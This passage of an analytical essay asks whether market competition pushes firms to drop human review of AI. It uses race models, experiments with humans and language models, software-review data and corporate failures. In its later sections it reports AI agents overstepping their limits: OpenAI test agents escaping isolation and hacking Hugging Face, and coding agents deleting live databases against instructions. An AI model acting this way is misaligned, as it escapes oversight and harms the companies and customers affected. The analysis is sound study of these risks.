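Adding more developers widens the range in which a rule helps. In short races it also removes the range in which safety spreads by itself, since one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize. But in all these versions the number of developers stays fixed and none goes out of business. The model therefore describes developers imitating one another and gives no evidence about whether careful firms would fail.

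### Firms that automate too much for their own good

In the earlier models, careless rivals gain speed and risk an accident. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a trap in which nothing goes wrong with the AI. Several identical firms decide what share of their workers to replace. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the entire saving, S, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker then spends less, including on the products these firms sell. The lost sales, ℓ, fall equally on all N firms, so the firm that laid off the worker bears only ℓ/N.

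Each additional worker is also harder to replace than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. The main result is that each firm replaces a share (S − ℓ/N)/k of its workers, whatever its rivals do. The firms' combined profit would be highest if each replaced a share (S − ℓ)/k. Each firm therefore exceeds that share by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both shares lie between zero and one.

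Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms and AI that costs 30 percent of a worker's wage. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their lost income. If the wage and k are both 1, S is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm then replaces 65 percent of its workers, although 35 percent would be best for the owners. Replacing 65 percent adds about 1.6 percent of the original wage bill to each firm's profit, compared with about 6.1 percent if they all replaced 35 percent.

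A single firm would avoid the trap because it would bear the whole loss of sales. More competition makes the trap worse, and so does AI that produces more than the workers it replaces, because each firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from the others, but none gains customers when they all do it. If replacing workers never gets harder and ℓ is larger than S, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each replaces its whole workforce and all the owners are poorer.

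The authors tested six remedies:

- A tax on each automated task solves the problem if it equals ℓ(1 − 1/N), because each firm then pays for the loss it causes its rivals. In the example the tax is 30 percent of a wage.
- Retraining helps by raising the income of workers who have lost their jobs, but it removes the trap only if they recover all of it.
- Giving workers a share of profits also helps, though firms would not do this voluntarily.
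- A universal basic income does not change how much firms automate, because they receive the extra sales whether they automate or not.
- A tax on profits doesn't change it either, since the level of automation that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after tax.
- An agreement among some of the firms reduces the excess, but the other firms stay outside it and each member gains by breaking it.

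The model covers one industry over a single period, and its result depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they find better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, firms automate too little rather than too much. Workers have sometimes done so in the long run, although many have suffered large and lasting losses.

The model is about jobs and does not include human control. A firm can replace 65 percent of its staff and still have its owner approve every large decision, or lay off nobody and let an AI decide what its staff do. Giving up human control would create a similar trap only if it harmed a firm's rivals, which could happen if one broker's bad quotes made shippers distrust every broker.

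The pressure in the basic version also differs from the one in the competitive-displacement argument. Each firm automates for the savings rather than from fear of falling behind, and it would automate just as much if its rivals did nothing.

### Putting people in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

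If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The player who moved furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

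Before the experiment, the researchers publicly registered two predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected each player's previously measured taste for gambling to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

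The rules may explain why the difference between 60 and 90 percent mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player whose rival always chose Safe could win the whole prize instead of half by choosing Unsafe just once. Because the risk depended on the share of Unsafe moves, that one move carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even in the 90 percent group. Many players may have seen that a small risk could gain them a lot.

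Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In their fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, for players whose own last move had been Safe and who had an average position in the race. This fits the competitive-displacement argument, in which one actor's carelessness leads others to be careless too.

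However, the researchers had not predicted this pattern, so the result is exploratory. A data set like this contains many possible patterns, and some will look convincing by chance. The usual significance tests don't correct for searching through many patterns. The result is a good reason to run another experiment that predicts the pattern in advance, but it can't replace that experiment.

The pattern is also weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered, which allows for differences between pairs. These differences matter because two bold players who happen to meet will both choose Unsafe often, even if neither reacts to the other. In this analysis, the effect of the rival's last move falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

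The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This difference was significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players whose own last move had been Unsafe, those who were behind were less likely to choose Unsafe next.

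Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that having one made people more careless. Testing that would require a comparison group of people who each played alone for a similar prize.

### Putting language models in the race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with AI models in place of people (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Individual people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while most of the AI models kept to a narrow range.

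Pham and colleagues also reconstructed the evolutionary model that went with the human experiment. With fairly strong selection, it predicted that players would choose Unsafe about 99 percent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent, and 2 percent at 90 percent. Real players chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had found that their model fitted people better when they assumed weak selection and more random behaviour. Models of this kind can therefore show the direction of an incentive's effect while greatly overstating how many people will respond to it.

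The instructions had a very large effect on the AI models. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive at six levels of risk tolerance, from very averse to very tolerant. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A firm that delegates its strategy to an AI could therefore become more careful or more reckless according to which model it buys and how somebody words the instructions, which are both still human decisions.

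It is unclear how well the AI models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not in the main comparison. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. In another test, showing the same model the consequences of each choice changed how it played.

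Races did not become steadily more dangerous as the number of players grew from three to five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. This differs from what the theoretical models suggest, but it is weak evidence against them because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

### What the models assume at the start

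All these works assume that being less careful or replacing people brings a gain, and none measures how large that gain is in real businesses. The table lists the main assumptions.

| Work | Assumed gain | Assumed prize | What rivals cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A team's score rises by exactly the amount of safety it gives up | One winner | Leave the race or sign a contract |
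| Han and colleagues | Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast in the main examples | 10,000 units, against 4 units a round | Leave the race or sign a contract |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | AI does each task more cheaply than a worker | No single prize, only shared sales | Enforce an agreement, or leave the industry in the basic version |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | 1.5 steps instead of 1 | 100 units, against at most 2.4 a round | Discuss or agree on their moves |

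The models exclude binding contracts, which would solve the prisoner's dilemma. Both brokers would sign a promise to keep review if a court would enforce it. The models therefore show what happens when coordination fails, but not that it must fail. Real firms can also merge, sell the business or find customers who do not care about speed.

These works also leave out the irreversibility in the competitive-displacement argument, in which people gradually lose the ability to take control back. Players in the experiment could go back to Safe in any round. A disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues is final, but it is an accident at the end of the race.

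Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list delegation to AI as a research question separate from races between developers and their regulation. They ask, for example, whether people who delegate to AI become more or less cooperative, which results about races do not answer.

The cost of staying careful is the most important assumption to check, because a small change to it can remove the brokers' dilemma. If Birch reviews only the oddest tenth of its quotes and still catches four-fifths of the errors, as in the earlier example, it keeps its $3 advantage over dropping review, whatever Alder does.

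## Whether human review is a lasting handicap

The argument's first premise is a lasting performance gap. Human review takes time, costs money, and sometimes makes a good decision worse, and any of these could cause such a gap. Delay is the most likely to last, because AI systems keep getting faster relative to people.

### How much one human step slows the rest

Imagine work that runs in cycles, in which a person's step takes up a share r of the original time. AI then makes everything else k times faster. The cycle now takes r + (1 − r)/k of its old length, so the overall speed-up is

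1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

The speed-up stays below 1/r however large k becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that cannot run in parallel limit how much extra processors help.

In a 10-hour cycle that includes 1 hour of human review, r is 0.1. If AI does the other 9 hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.09 hours and the whole cycle takes 1.09 hours, about 9.2 times faster than before. A rival that also hands the review to an equally fast machine finishes in 0.1 hours, 100 times faster than before.

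| How much faster AI makes its steps | Cycle with human review | Cycle with machine review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 hours (5.3 times faster) | 1 hour (10 times faster) |
| 100 times | 1.09 hours (9.2 times faster) | 0.1 hours (100 times faster) |
| 1,000 times | 1.009 hours (9.9 times faster) | 0.01 hours (1,000 times faster) |

This is the best argument that the gap lasts. In the first row the rival is about twice as fast as the firm with a human reviewer, and in the last row about 100 times as fast. But the difference in hours hardly changes. The careful firm is never more than an hour behind on any one job, a delay many customers would not notice. The ratio matters when each cycle builds on the one before, as in a series of experiments. With AI 100 times faster, the careful firm could finish 22 cycles in a day and its rival 240.

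The table also assumes that review is the only slow step. If five of the ten hours go to an experiment that nobody can shorten, then with AI working 100 times faster, the cycle takes 6.04 hours with human review and 5.05 hours without it, so the rival is only about 20 percent faster. AI research may be like this. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and named computing power as another limit.

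Where people take up most of the time, the same formula implies that a faster model saves little. If the 80 percent of session time that Claude spends waiting for people at Anthropic were all unavoidable, even an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by only a fifth. A company in that position gains far more by cutting the waiting than by buying a better model, so it would be strongly tempted to cut it even without competitors.

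### Review that does not hold up the work

A firm can keep human reviewers without making the work wait for them, for example by starting new cycles while a reviewer reads. In the 10-hour example, with AI 100 times faster, about 11 more cycles could start before the reviewer had finished with the first. If the reviewer rejects one cycle in 100, and each rejection spoils the 11 cycles built on it, the firm throws away roughly a tenth of its work, whereas waiting for each verdict would slow it down twelvefold. But the firm then needs about 11 reviewers working at the same time, so it pays more in wages to avoid the delay.

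If a person reviews only one cycle in ten, the average cycle takes 0.19 hours and the firm is about 53 times faster than at the start. Random sampling shows how often the system goes wrong, but nine-tenths of the errors still get through. Birch's method of holding only the oddest quotes catches more errors, provided that the odd ones can be identified.

People can also review an action after it happens if they can undo it, as software teams often can. Birch could send every quote immediately and reserve the right to correct it within ten minutes. It would keep the shippers who accept that condition and lose those who want a firm price. Payments are harder to take back. It therefore makes sense to have a person review the work just before a step that is hard to reverse. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair and then asking an engineer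 whether to put it into use.

In some markets even a slow review does no harm. A drug company gains almost nothing by saving an hour on one decision in a trial that lasts three years.

### Races too fast for people

Stock markets are the clearest case where speed decides who wins. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used message records from the London Stock Exchange to study races in which several firms react to the same news and try to trade first. In the shares of the largest British companies, a race happened about once a minute. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times longer.

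No firm could compete in these races while a person approved each trade, so the first premise is true here of review before a trade. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest price step that the exchange allowed, but there are so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimate their total value at around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, so most trading even in this market did not depend on winning one.

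People also kept other kinds of control. Trading firms limit what their programs may buy and how much they may lose, and European rules require the firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The races happen because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, which is a rule that people chose. Budish has long proposed that exchanges instead collect orders over a short interval and process them together, so that being a millionth of a second faster gives no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the trading costs caused by a thin supply of buyers and sellers by 17 percent. Trading is therefore weak evidence that speed must push people out of setting goals, though it is a fair model for other contests in which the first mover takes everything, including some military ones.

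### Where the bottleneck went in software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can inspect before accepting. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

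AI probably caused much of this increase but perhaps not all. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. They also checked whether developers had reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical code change had become larger.

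The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total had tripled, people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but they approved most of them without commenting.

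Review had become a handicap. Changes written with AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than similar changes by the same developer. Among changes that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from start to finish at the worst point, up from about 63 hours before AI use took off. The company let more changes bypass human review, late in the period through automatic approval, rather than making its reviewers faster, and overall waiting times came down again.

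The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. It should have risen if people had been catching many serious errors, so this is evidence that the company lost little by reviewing less. He and colleagues treat it cautiously, since reversals miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company was also unusually keen on AI. The study included no rival firm, so it cannot show whether the company would have lost business by continuing to have people review 89 percent of changes.

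The same drift is visible elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per line on changes with a trace of AI, and 46 percent as many on the others, as they had on all changes in early 2024. Some of the others probably involved AI too, since many uses leave no trace.

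Reviewers may be skimming partly because the work is harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds when the code was written by AI. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but about 9 percent more comments on each change.

Faster code writing also does not produce an equal increase in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, compared developers before and after they adopted three generations of AI tools. With all three, the number of saved changes to code rose by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent.

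Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no amount of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate a low elasticity, 0.25, between AI output and human effort. At a stage where the two initially matter equally, unlimited AI output would then raise the stage's output by only about 26 percent if people did no more work than before. This resembles the 1/r limit, and it makes the human step look like a severe handicap.

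But removing that step might not gain a firm much, because the next bottleneck is customers' attention. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps are poor or users have not found them. In either case, a company that released three times as much software without human review would be competing for the same amount of attention.

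### Whether the check still improves the result

Delay and cost would matter less if human review reliably made the results better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though researchers had long mostly assumed the pair would do better than either. The combinations lost in tasks that involved making decisions and gained in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to gain where people were better than the AI on their own and to lose where the AI was better.

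The likely reason is that a reviewer has to know when to overrule the machine. Suppose Birch's employee catches four-fifths of the $1,000 errors but also spoils one good quote in 500, at a cost of $500 each time, or about $1 per quote on average. When the system makes one error in 200 quotes, she saves $4 a quote, so reviewing is worth $3 before wages. When the system improves to one error in 1,000, she saves only 80 cents a quote, less than the $1 she loses. Review can therefore stop being worthwhile because the AI improved, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before, and this could be a second source of a lasting gap.

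The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used older AI systems, and many used the weakest arrangement, in which a person decides every case with the machine's suggestion in view. Newer evidence shows that the arrangement matters a great deal. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two kinds of screening. In one, two radiologists read each scan, which is the European standard. In the other, an AI system scored the scans, then two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. The second method required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists and found 29 percent more cancers.

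That is review by exception in a setting where mistakes are serious, and it outperformed the older, more laborious kind of review. The result doesn't show that the remaining radiologist was necessary, because no group had its scans read by the AI alone.

Research tasks at OpenAI give more recent evidence about steering, where a person corrects the AI during the work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without the intervention. A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents in October completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour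 tasks unaided and 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 23 and 13 percent in March, although researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over.

So a company that banned its researchers from helping the agents would currently fail at more than half of these tasks. The value of help also varies by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks outsiders overrate agents because they rely on benchmarks. He compares estimates of the longest tasks that agents finish 80 percent of the time. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure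 and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, people will remain useful in this work for longer than the benchmarks suggest. But the trend since March is still toward less need for them, and reviewers who stop practising may lose the skill that makes them useful.

The cost of people is becoming less decisive in some places. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Over 230 working days that is about $550,000, so the researcher's pay may no longer be the larger expense. The company that He and colleagues studied spent only $856 per developer on its main coding tool in April 2026, so the saving from doing without people would be much greater there.

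### Developers that delegate to different degrees

Frontier developers compete directly and keep people involved to different degrees, so comparing them is a rough test of the premise. If human steering were already a serious handicap, the developer that uses it most should be falling behind.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. It saw no significant speed-up in its own progress and credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according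 to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Anthropic probably delegates more. Its 26 percent figure for work led by Claude counts tasks that Claude mostly completed from a broad prompt while a person supervised. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on whether this helps. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

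This is the strongest sign so far that delegation is beneficial at a frontier developer, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

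In October, the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. But when OpenAI's staff were asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they still credited people with them. They said OpenAI's own coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

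All three companies are still competing. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The lead can change quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 replaced it 16 days later. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous best by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within about a week. The two companies that seem to delegate more therefore had the top scores that month, which fits the premise, but a lead of this size has often disappeared with the next release.

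Two deliberate slowdowns at OpenAI suggest that a developer can absorb a short interruption with little loss, though a check that recurred at every step would set it back more. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on Epoch's index, less than the margin of error on any model's score. In August it restricted work on its most advanced class of models, and the computing power devoted to them in the affected training fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

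This comparison cannot separate the effect of human steering from the effects of other differences between the companies, such as computing power, staff and data. The three companies also measure different things. A change to Google's code may have needed a person to steer it without ever waiting for approval, in which case Google could keep people heavily involved with little delay. Having a better model may also lead a company to delegate more, rather than the other way around. METR (2026) had already pointed out in July that faster progress alone does not show how much of it comes from AI. Data from three companies over a few months is far too limited to detect a handicap of a few percent a year, which could still add up to a large one over a decade.

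A single company could learn more by randomly choosing which of its teams keep human review for a year, then comparing the output and failures of teams with and without it, since all the teams would use the same models and computers.

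## Failures, liability and the strength of market selection

A handicap of a few percent a year drives careful firms out of the market only if selection is strong enough, which is the second premise of the competitive-displacement argument. Selection also has to favor the firms that delegate most to AI. Those firms may grow fastest, but they may also be the ones that collapse.

### How long a small advantage takes

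Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one that delegates more grows 2 percent a year relative to the other. After about 111 years, it will be nine times as large, with 90 percent of their combined business. With a 20 percent advantage, this takes about 12 years. The time in years is ln 9 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth advantage.

| Growth advantage per year | Years to become nine times as large | Yearly chance of ruin that cancels the advantage |
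|---|---|---|
| 1% | 221 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 111 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 45 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 23 | 9.1% |
| 20% | 12 | 16.7% |

The careful firm would have many more chances in 111 years than in 12 to copy its rival, merge with it or find customers who value care.

A cost saving also produces less growth than one might expect. Suppose Alder makes $35 a quote without review and Birch makes $30 with it. If both reinvest the same share of their profits, Birch might grow 6 percent a year and Alder 7 percent. Alder would then need about 234 years to become nine times as large as Birch. If Alder's owner spends the extra profit instead of reinvesting it, this will never happen, which was Winter's objection to strong selection. Alder could hurt Birch much faster by cutting its price by $5, if shippers choose mainly on price.

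Large differences in productivity persist between firms in the same industry. In 2004 the economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Less productive factories do close more often, so selection is real, but a firm that lost a tenth of its output to human review would still be well within that range. Selection may be stronger in software, because one company can serve nearly every customer at little extra cost and the best product can take most of a market within a few years.

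### Adding the chance of ruin

Let p be the yearly chance that delegation causes a failure big enough to close the firm. Each year, the delegating firm's expected size relative to its careful rival changes by a factor of (1 + g)(1 − p). The advantage vanishes when

p = g / (1 + g)

which is about 4.8 percent for a growth advantage of 5 percent. A failure that destroys part of a firm counts in proportion, so a 10 percent yearly chance of losing half the business does as much damage, on average, as a 5 percent chance of losing all of it.

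This seems to limit over-delegation, but only on average, and managers don't see averages. Suppose 100 firms delegate and 100 firms of the same size keep human review. The delegating firms have a growth advantage of 5 percent a year, but each has a 6 percent chance of ruin every year. After ten years about 54 of them are left, each 63 percent larger than a firm that kept human review. Together they are about 12 percent smaller than the 100 firms that kept it, assuming that nobody picks up the failed firms' customers. Selection has therefore favoured human review, yet the biggest firms all delegate. A manager who copies the biggest firms will make the wrong choice unless she also takes into account the 46 that closed.

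Failures can also come too late to protect careful firms. An AI system might work well for 15 years and then cause a disaster that closes every firm relying on it. With a 20 percent growth advantage, those firms would have had 90 percent of the market by year 12, and the careful firms might have closed before the disaster.

Firms that license the same AI model can also fail on the same day for the same reason, leaving few survivors to learn from the mistake. A government may rescue them all because it cannot let a whole industry stop. Managers have little incentive to avoid shared failures, since a manager who fails alongside everyone else usually keeps more of her reputation than one who loses customers by being slow.

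Finally, p includes only the failures that close the firm. If a firm has a 6 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, but only one disaster in five closes it, its yearly chance of ruin is 1.2 percent. With a growth advantage of 5 percent, it will do very well even though its disasters harm other people. A court can take only what a firm has, so a company worth $10 million that does $100 million of damage loses at most $10 million.

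### Three firms that paid for their mistakes

Knight Capital, which handled about 10 percent of all trading in American shares, let an automated router split large orders into small ones and choose which stock exchanges to send them to. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order against the firm by the SEC, the American securities regulator, a technician installing new code in July 2012 missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the switch that turned on the new code also turned on the old function.

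On 1 August the old function started running. It kept sending orders because it did not record that customers had already received their shares. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff could have stopped the failure but didn't. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk depended on someone watching a screen that did not show the limits. When staff tried to repair the fault while trading continued, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the problem to those servers. The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. It also faulted Knight for having no automatic limit that would have stopped the orders.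 The case supports human review of changes to a fast system, but it counts against relying on people to supervise the system while it runs.

Investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and the firm later merged with Getco, another automated trading company, as Finextra reported. The rescuers put in $400 million for roughly 70 percent of the company, so existing shareholders bore most of the cost. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, which was small next to the loss (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Knight's orders also moved prices, which hurt some other traders and helped others. Automated trading continued after Knight's failure.

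Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but did not consider what else could go wrong.

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell. It relied on software to forecast each house's price some months ahead, and from early 2021 its automated estimate served as the opening cash offer on some homes. That autumn it found that it had overpaid for thousands of houses. It wrote down their value by $304 million in one quarter, expected to lose at least $240 million more in the next, closed the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. The losses fell on its shareholders and employees, while many of the sellers got a good price.

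Market selection worked quickly here because Zillow bore the losses. But it ended only the programme, because Zillow still had a profitable business selling advertising to estate agents. Opendoor, a rival that also priced houses with software, stayed in the market. House prices were also moving unusually in 2021, and human buyers might have overpaid too.

Cruise and Waymo make a better comparison, because both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misleading officials about the dragging. Cruise took its taxis off the road, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors, Cruise's main owner, stopped funding the taxi business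 after spending more than $10 billion on it, while Waymo kept expanding.

The outcome suggests, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, that a careless company can lose to a careful one. But both companies had removed the driver, so the case is little evidence of whether a firm that kept human drivers would survive. Officials and Cruise's parent company also largely decided the outcome. If Cruise had not needed a permit, it might have compensated the injured woman and continued operating.

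### Agents that acted without approval

In the most serious recent case, an AI developer's agents harmed another company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) describes the lawsuit's allegation that 700 agents took 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

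Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which did not know at first who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Much of the defence was also automated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI-assisted system first noticed the intrusion, and that the company used AI agents to reconstruct the attackers' actions while its staff worked around the clock.

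As PYMNTS points out, the company that suffers such a break-in pays to clean it up. The immediate consequences for OpenAI included the two-week training pause. By November it was again roughly level with the leading developer, so it had suffered little in the market.

The law may still do so. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling it a public nuisance and asking the court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states have also demanded an account of what happened. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

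Most failures are much smaller. In April 2026 an AI coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a problem with a login credential while working on a test system. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what turned out to be the company's live database, along with the backups. This took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental companies lost bookings, and some could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars. The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data.

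Nolan (2025) reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in 2025, although the user had explicitly told it not to proceed without human approval. The case is worrying for anyone who relies on instructions to control an agent, because telling it to wait for approval is a weaker safeguard than a system that blocks it from acting until a person approves.

Incidents like these may be common. In *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, Cawley (2026) reports that the effects reached the firms' business or their customers. Respondents may differ about what counts as rogue. But if close to half of British firms have had such an incident, and very few have closed because of one, the yearly chance of ruin is probably far below 4.8 percent. The risk of ruin then does little to limit over-delegation, at least for the jobs that firms currently give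 to agents.

### What the survivors changed

A firm that survives a failure can put people back in control or improve the automation. Most of these firms did some of each.

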